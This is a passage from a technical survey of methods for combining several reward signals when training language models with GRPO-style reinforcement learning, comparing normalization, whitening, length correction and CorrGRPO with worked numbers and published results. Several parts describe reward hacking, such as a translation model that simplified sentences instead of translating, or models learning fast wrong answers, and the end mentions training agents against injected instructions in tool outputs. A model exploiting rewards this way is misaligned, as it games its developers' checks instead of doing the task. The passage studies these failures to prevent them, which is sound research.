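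The Japanese runs showed the same pattern. GRPO raised the Llama model's readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and in one published example the GRPO-trained model simplified the English sentence instead of translating it. MO-GRPO reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for BLEURT. With Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, GRPO improved readability without lowering BLEURT, so unequal scales do not always lead to hacking.

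An ablation in the same paper estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on translation data from 2021, and kept them fixed during training. This also prevented the hacking, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. The paper concludes that the key is to give each reward a reasonable scale, not to divide within each group. It warns that fixed statistics may work poorly in some domains, since means and spreads differ between news, speech and literary text. A per-prompt baseline would remove the differences in means but not those in spread.

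The remaining language experiment combined a general reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. The two conflict because the reward model tends to score long answers higher. For a Qwen model, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both nearly unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44, which the paper presents as the right outcome when two opposed rewards both matter.

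Two standardized rewards with correlation $\rho$ have a sum with standard deviation $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, which is 1.41 at $\rho=0$ and 0.45 at $\rho=-0.9$. MO-GRPO doesn't rescale the sum, so its updates shrink as the rewards conflict more. This suggests another reading of the run, in which a developer who wanted better answers of the same length would have gained very little.

### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the same method to fix a different problem with GRPO. Suppose two responses are scored by two pass-or-fail rewards with equal weights. If their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, using a standard deviation that divides by $n-1$. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response now passes both tests. Normalizing each reward before adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 for totals of 0 and 2, so passing both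 tests leads to a larger update than passing one.

The example is a weaker argument for GDPO than it seems, because Dr. GRPO separates the two cases in the same proportion, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues also describe three responses with a total of 1 each, where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three responses an advantage of zero, rather than the nonzero advantages they expect, because each response's two normalized scores cancel. In larger groups, GDPO does produce more distinct advantage values than either GRPO or Dr. GRPO.

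GDPO adds one step to MO-GRPO. It standardizes the summed advantages over the whole batch:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{A_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantages in each group already average zero, so this step only divides everything in the batch by one number. It stops the updates from growing with the number of rewards and leaves the balance between them unchanged. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

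The first experiment trained models to call software tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
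| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's lead over GRPO is modest. The 0% is more surprising, because dropping the division leaves the ratio of the two marginal weights unchanged on every prompt. It changes only how much each prompt counts. If four responses are equally correct and two of them have the right format, their advantages without the division are ±0.5, compared with ±3 on a prompt where two responses score 3 for correctness and two score −3. GRPO gives ±1 on both prompts. The division likely strengthened the updates on prompts where only the format varied, and without it those updates were probably too weak for the model to learn the format.

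In the mathematics experiment, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained / GRPO / GDPO | Over the limit: untrained / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
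| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. GDPO had fewer overlong responses in all fifteen. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so their spreads differed only because their pass rates differed.

The per-group division may explain the better control of length. Suppose 15 of 16 responses stay within the limit and 8 of the 16 are correct. The standard deviations are 0.24 for length and 0.5 for correctness, so an overlong response loses about twice as much as a wrong one under GDPO, rather than the same amount as under GRPO. GDPO therefore still gives the model a strong incentive to avoid the last few violations. With three rewards on programming problems, GDPO likewise matched GRPO's pass rates and produced fewer bugs and fewer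 overlong responses. Changing the weight on length had little effect until the weight was quite small.

### When a reward hardly varies

The main drawback of per-group division is that it magnifies small differences when a reward model gives all the responses nearly the same score. Suppose a second prompt has the same helpfulness scores as before, but harmlessness scores of only plus or minus 0.02, a difference that could easily be noise. In the last column of the table, the scores are centered by prompt and divided by one standard deviation per reward model, computed over both prompts.

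| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | GRPO advantage | Normalized in the group, then added | Centered, then divided by the pooled deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −0.02 | 1.33 | 0.34 | 1.28 |
| B | 4 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| C | 2 | 0.02 | −0.44 | 0.55 | −0.38 |
| D | 0 | −0.02 | −1.35 | −2.34 | −1.40 |

Normalizing within the group moves both B and C ahead of A, even though C is 4 points less helpful than A and only 0.04 more harmless. The spread in harmlessness on this prompt is 0.02, so its marginal weight is $1/0.02 = 50$, compared with 2.24 on the first prompt. The small constant in the denominator barely reduces this weight, since *MO-GRPO* sets it to 0.0001.

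*RAGEN-2* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of gradient noise in one of its propositions. For a single reward with a given amount of noise, the lowest possible squared error of the normalized gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward's variance on that prompt. Harmlessness has a variance of 0.2 on the first prompt and 0.0004 on the second, so the minimum error is 500 times higher on the second, other things being equal.

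A small spread isn't always noise, though. *MO-GRPO* also includes a simulation in which a policy chooses among 50 options and three rewards measure the same underlying value, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. The reward with the smallest spread was the most accurate, and equalizing the spreads helped the policy find good options sooner. To tell whether a small spread is noise, a developer needs to check how reliable the reward model's small differences are, for instance by comparing them with human judgments of the policy's own responses.

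GRPO also amplifies small differences, but only when the total reward barely varies. This can happen when two rewards nearly cancel or when the main reward is constant. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that opposed rewards can push GRPO's shared denominator toward zero and turn noise into large advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that rarely succeed at long tasks and also get a small reward for predicting what will happen next. When every attempt in a group fails, only the small reward varies, and dividing by the spread cancels its coefficient, as it did the diversity reward's weight earlier. Training collapsed, but the damage disappeared in a control that subtracted the group mean without dividing by the spread.

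Normalizing before adding handles this case better because each weight is applied after the division. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and a format bonus has a weight of 0.05. If every answer in a group is wrong and half the responses have the right format, GRPO gives the format bonus advantages of about ±1, while normalizing each reward first gives ±0.05. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a reward that is constant within the group contributes zero. The other rewards keep their own weights.

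With equal weights this protection disappears. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that generates several tokens at once, and rewards both accuracy and speed after normalizing each. If every answer in a group is wrong, speed alone determines the update, and the model can learn to give wrong answers quickly. The method therefore discards any prompt where every answer is wrong, and also any prompt where the speeds are too similar. Training without this filter eventually collapsed.

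### One success in sixteen

For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate $p$ in the group, a success has a standardized score of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. If one of 16 responses succeeds, it gets 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight succeed, each success gets only 1. A checker that wrongly accepts a single answer in a group of 16 and rejects the rest therefore produces a very strong update toward that answer. The maximum score in a group of 16 is 3.87, because no score in a group of $G$ can lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations above the mean.

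The whole update is less extreme than you would expect from the single advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) writes the GRPO update for a pass-or-fail reward as $\sigma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the average gradients of the successes and the failures. Without the division, it would be $\sigma^2\Delta$. For the same $\Delta$, a prompt with one success in 16 gets 48% of the update that a prompt with a pass rate of one half gets under GRPO, and 23% under Dr. GRPO. The division roughly doubles the relative influence of hard prompts, and does the same for very easy ones. Dr. GRPO removes it to avoid this bias, and so does DeepSeek-V3.2, according to Liu and colleagues. Someone who thinks rare successes are especially informative might prefer to keep it.

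Scores with many possible values have no such limit on amplification. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward in training language models to make recommendations. With eight responses per group and a pass-or-fail reward, the nonzero standard deviations differ by a factor of at most 1.51. The alternative reward is the share of people who named the recommended item. If one response in a group matches an item that 1 of 40 people named, and the rest match nothing, it gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. In one run with this reward, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A run with a control on length remained stable, so the amplification doesn't always lead to failure.

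Learned reward models behave like vote shares, because their scores can differ by any amount. GDPO's favorable results come mainly from rewards of 0 or 1, so they may not carry over to learned reward models.

Very small groups lose information in a different way. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Normalizing each reward before adding therefore becomes a weighted vote, in which each reward model adds a fixed amount to whichever response it scores higher, whether the gap is 0.04 or 4. Even so, the translation runs in *MO-GRPO* avoided readability hacking with groups of two.

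### Equal sums with different advantages

Normalizing each reward before adding them can give two responses different advantages even if their weighted raw scores have the same total. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) say that GRPO loses this information. They prove that, with the other responses held fixed, GRPO's advantage for a response depends on its rewards only through their sum. A caption that is accurate but incomplete can then get the same advantage as one that is complete but inaccurate.

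What replaces it is partly a matter of rarity. In the following group, two pass-or-fail rewards have equal weights.

| Response | First reward | Second reward | Total | GRPO advantage | Normalized, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

E ranks higher because it is the only response that earns the first reward. If the developer meant passing either test to be worth the same, GRPO's tie is correct and the new ranking departs from the stated objective. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses scored for correctness and format. Two have the same total, and GDPO ranks the less correct one higher.

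This criticism has less force for learned reward models, because equal raw totals mean little when the units are arbitrary. The claim about lost information is also too strong. Within any one group, normalizing first still reduces each response to a single weighted sum, with weights of $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$, so it can break some ties and create others. In the running example, B and C have raw totals of 4.2 and 2.6 but equal normalized totals. The number of distinct advantages is therefore a poor measure of quality, which depends on whether the exchange rate between the rewards is the one the developer wants.

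Ye and colleagues' ablation is stronger evidence for separate normalization than their theorem. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to describe images, with rewards for precision, coverage and language quality, all between 0 and 1. On DCScore, which measures how correct and complete a description is, the untrained model scored 43.3. Training with separate normalization raised the score to 52.0 and the average length from 131 tokens to 203, while GRPO on the summed rewards lowered them to 38.0 and 96 tokens. Putting the rewards in the same range evidently wasn't enough to balance them well. The ablation has no run that divides each reward by one fixed standard deviation, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from rescaling itself and how much from rescaling each prompt differently.

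### A per-prompt mean with a batch-wide deviation

For the two example prompts, the table compares both orders with the previous section's method, which centers rewards by prompt and divides them by one batch-wide deviation per reward model. The exchange rate is how many helpfulness points one harmlessness point is worth.

| Method | Variance share of harmlessness, prompts 1 and 2 | Exchange rate, prompts 1 and 2 |
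|---|---|---|
| Add raw scores, then divide (GRPO) | −4.5% and 0.01% | 1 and 1 |
| Normalize in the group, then add | 50% and 50% | 5 and 112 |
| Center by prompt, divide by the batch-wide deviation, then add | 77% and 0.4% | 7.1 and 7.1 |

Per-group normalization gives each reward a fixed share of the update on every prompt, but the exchange rate between rewards then varies from prompt to prompt. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation keeps the exchange rate constant and lets the shares vary, which seems the better choice for helpfulness and harmlessness. Harmlessness should determine the update when some responses are dangerous and others aren't, and should have little effect when all of them are about equally safe. With per-group normalization, it would count as much for a question about baking as for one about explosives.

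A steady exchange rate between rewards also makes the objective easier to state. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that dividing by the group's standard deviation reweights each prompt by a factor that depends on the sampled responses and the current policy, so the expected update generally differs from the gradient of the original objective. Dividing after adding changes only how much each prompt counts, while dividing before adding also changes the trade-off between the rewards. A developer can combine the methods by dividing each reward by its standard deviation across the batch and then applying GRPO to the sum, which preserves the exchange rate within every prompt.

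Few direct comparisons exist, and they don't clearly favor either choice. In *MO-GRPO*, frozen statistics nearly matched per-group normalization. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, dividing by a batch-level deviation kept training stable when the rewards were shares of votes, but per-group scaling gave better results on a two-billion-parameter model.

A plain weighted sum sometimes does about as well as either method. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained image generators with PickScore (a Bradley-Terry model that mostly captures aesthetic appeal) and a checklist score for following the prompt. This setup is closer to ordinary RLHF than one that uses two automatic checks. The paper warns that weights on raw scores are extremely hard to tune, yet GDPO won only 51.3% of comparisons against a direct weighted sum. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error is about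 1.6 points, so the result is compatible with no difference.

Per-group division makes more sense for pass-or-fail rewards, where amplification has a limit, or when a developer wants every reward to count equally on every prompt. For continuous scores, a simple safeguard is to set a minimum for the denominator, such as half the batch-wide deviation. On the second example prompt, that minimum would be 0.16, and the harmlessness scores would become ±0.13 instead of ±1.

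### Methods that weight or damp the division

Several papers from 2026 modify the per-group division. The method in *DVAO* multiplies each normalized reward by the standard deviation that the normalization has just divided by:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k(x)\,z_{k,i}}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l(x)} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\big(r_k(x,y_i)-\bar r_k(x)\big)}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l(x)}.$$

Jiang and colleagues present this as giving more weight to rewards with a stronger signal. On the right-hand side, the division cancels, leaving the raw scores with their original relative scales. DVAO differs from GRPO only in the denominator, which is the sum of the separate standard deviations instead of the standard deviation of the sum. In the running example, the denominator is 2.68 for DVAO and 2.10 for GRPO, so DVAO's advantages are 78% of GRPO's and helpfulness still dominates. DVAO avoids one source of amplification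 because its denominator doesn't shrink when rewards oppose each other, but it does not put reward models on a common scale.

DVAO did well in Jiang and colleagues' tests, where the rewards already lay between 0 and 1. On five mathematics benchmarks, a four-billion-parameter model trained with DVAO averaged 42.2% accuracy, and 99.9% of its responses were within the length limit. With GRPO on the summed rewards, the figures were 39.0% and 96.4%. GDPO did far worse on accuracy. DVAO and GRPO make the same trade-off within any one group, so DVAO's gain over GRPO must come from how heavily it weights different prompts.

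Other methods keep the per-group division and adjust the weights. *SAW* (2026) changes them with the stage of training, on top of either GRPO or GDPO. SA-MRPO, the method of Wang and colleagues in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduces the weight of a reward as its batch average approaches its maximum:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the average reward as a fraction of its range, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reduction. With $\gamma = 0$ the method is GDPO. If the length reward averages 0.92, correctness averages 0.53 and $\gamma$ is 0.75, the length reward has about a quarter of its nominal weight relative to correctness.

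Wang and colleagues compared these methods on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, with rewards for correctness and length. The results after training are averages over two or three runs and four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
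| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO produced the shortest responses of the methods shown, but its accuracy was five points lower than the untrained model's. Reducing the weight of the nearly satisfied length reward recovered that accuracy but made responses longer, so SA-MRPO's lead over GDPO comes from balancing accuracy and length differently. GDPO also beat DVAO here, whereas Jiang and colleagues found the reverse, so the rankings of these methods evidently depend on the task and settings.

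SA-MRPO reduces the influence of a reward when it is close to its upper limit across the whole batch. It doesn't detect individual prompts on which a reward varies only by noise, because $s_k$ is the same for every prompt. It also needs a known upper limit for each reward. A Bradley-Terry score has no upper limit, so a developer would have to choose one before applying the method to a learned reward model.

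## Correct for reward models that overlap

Three or more rewards can differ in influence even when they all have the same spread, as in the dean's example, because correlated rewards reinforce or cancel one another in the sum. Suppose a developer standardizes two helpfulness models and one harmlessness model and gives each a weight of 1. The helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with harmlessness. The variance of the sum is $3 + 2(0.9) = 4.8$, so each helpfulness model has a variance share of $1.9/4.8 = 40\%$, and harmlessness has only 21%. If the helpfulness models were exact copies, the sum would contain one helpfulness score with a marginal weight of 2. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out the same problem in checklists for grading responses, where equal weights give repeated credit to a property that several criteria describe.

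Opposed rewards cancel instead. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of −0.9, and a third reward, for format, is uncorrelated with both. The variance of the sum is $3 - 1.8 = 1.2$. Format accounts for 83% of it, and the other two for 8% each. All three marginal weights are still 1, but the sum of helpfulness and harmlessness hardly varies across the policy's responses, so format determines most of the update.

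Correcting for a correlation between two reward models makes sense when both measure the same thing. If they measure separate goals, such as helpfulness and honesty, a response that is better on both should gain from both, even if the two usually go together. A developer can't tell which case applies from the correlation alone. A better test is to read the responses on which the two models disagree most. If people see a real difference in those responses, the models probably measure different qualities.

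### Full whitening

Unlike the `whiten` function in RLHF code, whitening in the statistical sense also removes the correlations. Let $z$ be the vector of standardized scores and $\Sigma$ their correlation matrix. The combined reward is

$$R = w^\top \Sigma^{-1/2} z,$$

where $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is the inverse of $\Sigma$. Other matrices also remove the correlations, but this one keeps the whitened scores as close as possible to the rewards they came from. The marginal weights on the standardized scores are $v = \Sigma^{-1/2}w$. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$ and nominal weights $a$ and $b$, they are

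$$v_1 = u + d, \quad v_2 = u - d, \quad \text{with} \quad u = \frac{a+b}{2}\,(1+\rho)^{-1/2}, \quad d = \frac{a-b}{2}\,(1-\rho)^{-1/2}.$$

In the running example $\rho = -0.4$, which gives

$$\Sigma^{-1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.068 & 0.223 \\ 0.223 & 1.068 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Whitened helpfulness is therefore 1.068 times standardized helpfulness plus 0.223 times standardized harmlessness. The table's last two columns show sums with a weight of 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness.

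| Response | Whitened helpfulness | Whitened harmlessness | Sum without whitening | Sum with whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.134 | −1.134 | 1.342 | 1.134 |
| B | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1.342 | 1.732 |
| C | −0.179 | 1.333 | 0.447 | 0.976 |
| D | −1.533 | −0.777 | −3.130 | −3.842 |

With equal weights, $d$ is zero and both marginal weights are 1.291. Whitening then multiplies the sum of the two standardized scores by 1.291, and GRPO's division cancels this factor. The same cancellation occurs for any two equally weighted rewards, so whitening matters only when the weights are unequal or there are three or more rewards.

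With weights of 2 and 1, the marginal weights become 2.36 and 1.51, a ratio of 1.56 to 1, and B moves ahead of A. If the correlation were +0.4, the marginal weights would be 1.91 and 0.62, a ratio of 3.07 to 1. When the correlation is positive, the reward with the smaller weight already tends to rise with the other, so whitening gives it less weight.

Whitening removes only part of the double counting. It gives each of the two helpfulness models from the start of this section a marginal weight of 0.73 and the harmlessness model a weight of 1. Each reward then accounts for one third of the variance, so helpfulness still accounts for two thirds. As the two helpfulness models become closer to exact copies, their combined marginal weight falls toward 1.41. It would be 2 without whitening, and the developer presumably wanted 1.

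Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ instead would reduce the combined weight to 1. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* mentions this option but doesn't test it. The option is also riskier because, with nominal weights of 2 and 1, the lower-weighted reward's marginal weight turns negative at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for $\Sigma^{-1/2}$.

### What can go wrong

Whitening magnifies the differences between near-duplicate reward models. At a correlation of 0.98, it stretches the difference between two scores ten times as much as their sum. If the two models were trained on the same data with different random seeds, that difference is mostly noise. It cancels out of the reward only when the two scores have equal weights.

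The lighter reward can even end up with a negative marginal weight, so that training pays the policy to lower it. For two rewards this happens when

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2},$$

which is 0.8 for weights of 2 and 1, and 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3.

WAS-PO, the method in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, ran into this problem when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Correct answers had a weight of 1 and format had a weight of 0.3, and a wrong answer earned no credit for format. Early in training the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, which makes the marginal weights 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. With GDPO, accuracy and the format reward both reached 0.86. The correlation soon dropped, to about 0.41 at step 50,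 but WAS-PO used a slow moving average of past correlations, which kept the format weight negative for longer. The paper warns that the same could happen to a safety reward with the smaller weight.

Even without a reversal, each whitened score is a mix of the original rewards. When two rewards have a correlation of 0.9, the first whitened score is 1.94 times the first reward minus 1.22 times the second. Its correlation is 0.85 with the first reward and 0.53 with the second. A developer who puts a weight of 2 on "whitened helpfulness" is therefore weighting this mix, not specifying how much helpfulness itself counts.

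Estimating the matrix also takes many samples. With 32 independent responses and a true correlation of 0.8, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.06. For weights of 2 and 1, the lighter reward's marginal weight is 0.16 if the estimate is one standard error too low and −0.24 if it is one standard error too high. WAS-PO's bound on the squared error of the whitened weights grows with the square of the number of rewards and the inverse cube of the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. That eigenvalue is close to zero when two rewards nearly coincide, so the error may be largest for the overlapping rewards that the correction is meant to handle.

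For Bradley-Terry models, the correlations must come from scores centered by prompt. Suppose two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, but their prompt offsets are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 3. The correlation over all prompts is then only 0.09, and whitening with it would barely correct for the overlap.

### The evidence for whitening

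WAS-PO's main experiments trained the same small model to call software tools, with rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure. Held-out accuracy gives partial credit for partly correct calls.

| Number of rewards | Training reward, WAS-PO compared with GDPO | Held-out accuracy: GRPO / GDPO / WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5% | 0.479 / 0.474 / 0.457 |
| 3 | +3.8% | 0.397 / 0.446 / 0.438 |
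| 4 | +3.9% | 0.519 / 0.516 / 0.486 |

WAS-PO's higher training reward with three and four rewards didn't carry over to new prompts. The gain may not come from whitening, because WAS-PO also replaces GDPO's per-group normalization with one mean and standard deviation for the whole batch. The only control with the same batch normalization but no whitening used two rewards. It reached a training reward of 0.965, against 0.972 with whitening, which is about the difference between repeated runs.

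In a larger test at the Chinese company Meituan, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used whitening to train the language model LongCat-Flash on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing (*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*). They whitened only the rewards that occur together in a task. The writing task combines a learned reward model with a checklist score and a length reward.

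On a smaller model, adding whitening to GDPO raised five of seven benchmark scores, lowered one and left one unchanged. Instruction following improved the most, from 78.6 to 81.3. In creative writing, where the learned reward model should matter most, whitening raised the score from 24.0 to 25.2 when added to GDPO but lowered it from 27.5 to 21.5 when added to a quantile-based normalization. All four creative writing scores were below the untrained model's 30.1.

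The algebra above also makes it hard to attribute the gains to decorrelation. Bai and colleagues weight all rewards equally, and three of their four tasks have only two rewards. If those two have equal variance, whitening only changes how much the task counts in the mixture. For the full-size model, the combined method beat GRPO on creative writing by 89.0% to 82.5%, but Bai and colleagues did no full-size run that removed only the whitening.

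The most favorable evidence for whitening comes from grading criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of weighting pass-or-fail criteria that a language model wrote for each prompt. On a set of 10,200 human preferences, with GPT-4o as the judge, the weighted scores matched the human preference 71.2% of the time with equal weights, 72.6% with weights chosen by a language model, and 73.7% with whitened weights. Whitened weights also gave the smoothest training curves when the criteria served as a reward for reinforcement learning. Whitening suits a set of about twenty overlapping yes-or-no criteria because nobody has a firm view on how much each one should count.

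So almost no RLHF work has directly tested full whitening on several learned reward models. WAS-PO didn't use learned reward models, and Bai and colleagues used one alongside other kinds of reward. Shen, Qiu and colleagues worked with criteria judged one at a time.

### Merge duplicates or lower their weights

Merging is the simplest remedy when two reward models measure the same quality. A developer averages their standardized scores, standardizes the average again, and gives it one weight. In the opening example, helpfulness and harmlessness then have equal shares. Averaging also reduces any noise that the two models don't share, while whitening with unequal weights can magnify it. WAS-PO recommends merging near-duplicates or leaving them unwhitened.

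For long checklists, text similarity can help find duplicate criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits criteria during training to limit overfitting, and groups those with similar wording so that it omits them together. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 30% chance of omission, omitting them independently removes the requirement only 2.7% of the time, whereas omitting them as a group removes it 30% of the time.

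When two rewards overlap but differ enough to keep both, lowering their weights by hand is usually sufficient. One formula for starting weights gives each standardized reward the sum of $1-\rho_{jk}$ over all the other rewards. Each helpfulness model in the example then gets $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$ and harmlessness gets 2, which gives harmlessness a variance share of 47%. These weights can't be negative, because no correlation exceeds 1. *MatrixReward* (2026) also lowers the weights of criteria that correlate with others, then combines the result with separate ratings of importance. The ratings matter because a reward can be weakly correlated with the others without being important.

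### Remove the effect of length

Length needs a different remedy, because a developer usually doesn't want it in the reward at all. Reward models often score long answers higher, and adding several such models adds up their preference for length. Linear regression removes the part of each score that length predicts:

$$r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k\,\ell, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)},$$

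where $\ell$ is the length of the response and both variables are centered by prompt. Suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2 points, length has one of 100 words, and their correlation is 0.6. Then $\lambda$ is 0.012 points per word, and the adjusted score has a standard deviation of 1.6. Standardizing should come after this step, or the adjusted reward would have only 80% of its intended weight.

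*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) applies this idea in ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 separate ratings. Most of the ratings correlated strongly with predicted verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each one. The multiple is chosen to make the adjusted rating's rank correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset. A small network then sets nonnegative weights on the adjusted ratings for each prompt. The adjustment in effect gives verbosity a negative weight, which is deliberate here, unlike the reversals caused by whitening. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it builds on, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verbosity adjustment.

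*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds the separation into the reward model's training. The model has two output heads whose sum is trained to predict human choices. An extra loss pushes one head's correlation with length toward 1 and the other's toward 0, and reinforcement learning uses only the second head. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar response lengths, GPT-4 and human raters preferred the resulting policies to ones trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

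The near-zero correlation overstates the success. When people preferred the shorter of two responses, the new model scored that response higher 45% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary model. Together with its accuracy on the other pairs, this implies that the new model still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. People chose the longer response in 66%. One likely reason for the remaining gap is that the extra loss measures correlation over a batch of different prompts, which can hide a preference for longer responses within each prompt.

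Chen and colleagues also note that the covariance between reward and length can change constantly during training, so a fixed penalty becomes outdated. So does a fixed $\lambda_k$, which a developer should recompute from the current policy's responses. Regression removes the reward for any real benefit of longer answers, so it suits tasks where extra length is mostly padding.

### CorrGRPO changes the size of updates

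*CorrGRPO*, which Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, also uses correlations, but for a different purpose. It keeps the weighted sum of raw rewards in the numerator and replaces GRPO's denominator:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\big(r_k(x,y_i)-\bar r_k(x)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sum_k \rho_{jk}}}.$$

CorrGRPO replaces the covariances in GRPO's denominator with correlations, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1 and leaving out rewards that are constant in the group. All the responses to a prompt share this denominator, so CorrGRPO multiplies GRPO's advantages on each prompt by one positive number and leaves the ratio of the marginal weights unchanged. In the running example, the denominator is $\sqrt{2-0.8} = 1.095$ instead of 2.098, so every advantage is 1.9 times GRPO's and helpfulness still dominates.

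In the paper's example with four responses and three rewards, described earlier, the first two rewards nearly agree, and each has a correlation of only 0.110 with the large-scale third reward. In GRPO's denominator, the covariance of the first two (0.171) is slightly smaller than either one's covariance with the third (0.173). CorrGRPO's denominator uses correlations instead, and the correlation between the first two is nearly nine times either one's correlation with the third. The entries of the correlation matrix add up to 5.39 and those of the covariance matrix to 15.55, so CorrGRPO's advantages are $\sqrt{15.55/5.39} = 1.70$ times GRPO's.

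CorrGRPO doesn't correct double counting. If a developer adds the same reward twice along with a third reward, the duplicated reward still has twice its intended weight relative to the third. If the duplicated reward is the only one in the sum, the advantage doesn't change, because its numerator and denominator both double.

Hu and colleagues trained code-writing models of four sizes with their seven coding rewards. The table shows the average share of problems the models solved on the first attempt across four benchmarks.

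| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO had the best average at every size. On the 228 LeetCode test problems, its lead over GDPO ranged from one problem for the smallest model to 18 for the largest. In tool calling, it beat GRPO by about two to three points on average for each of three models.

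Another experiment used goals closer to helpfulness and harmlessness, rewarding agents equally for finishing a user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. CorrGRPO raised a three-billion-parameter model's combined score on the two goals from 60.1% to 89.6%. It changed the scores of two larger models by +1.5 and −0.6 points.

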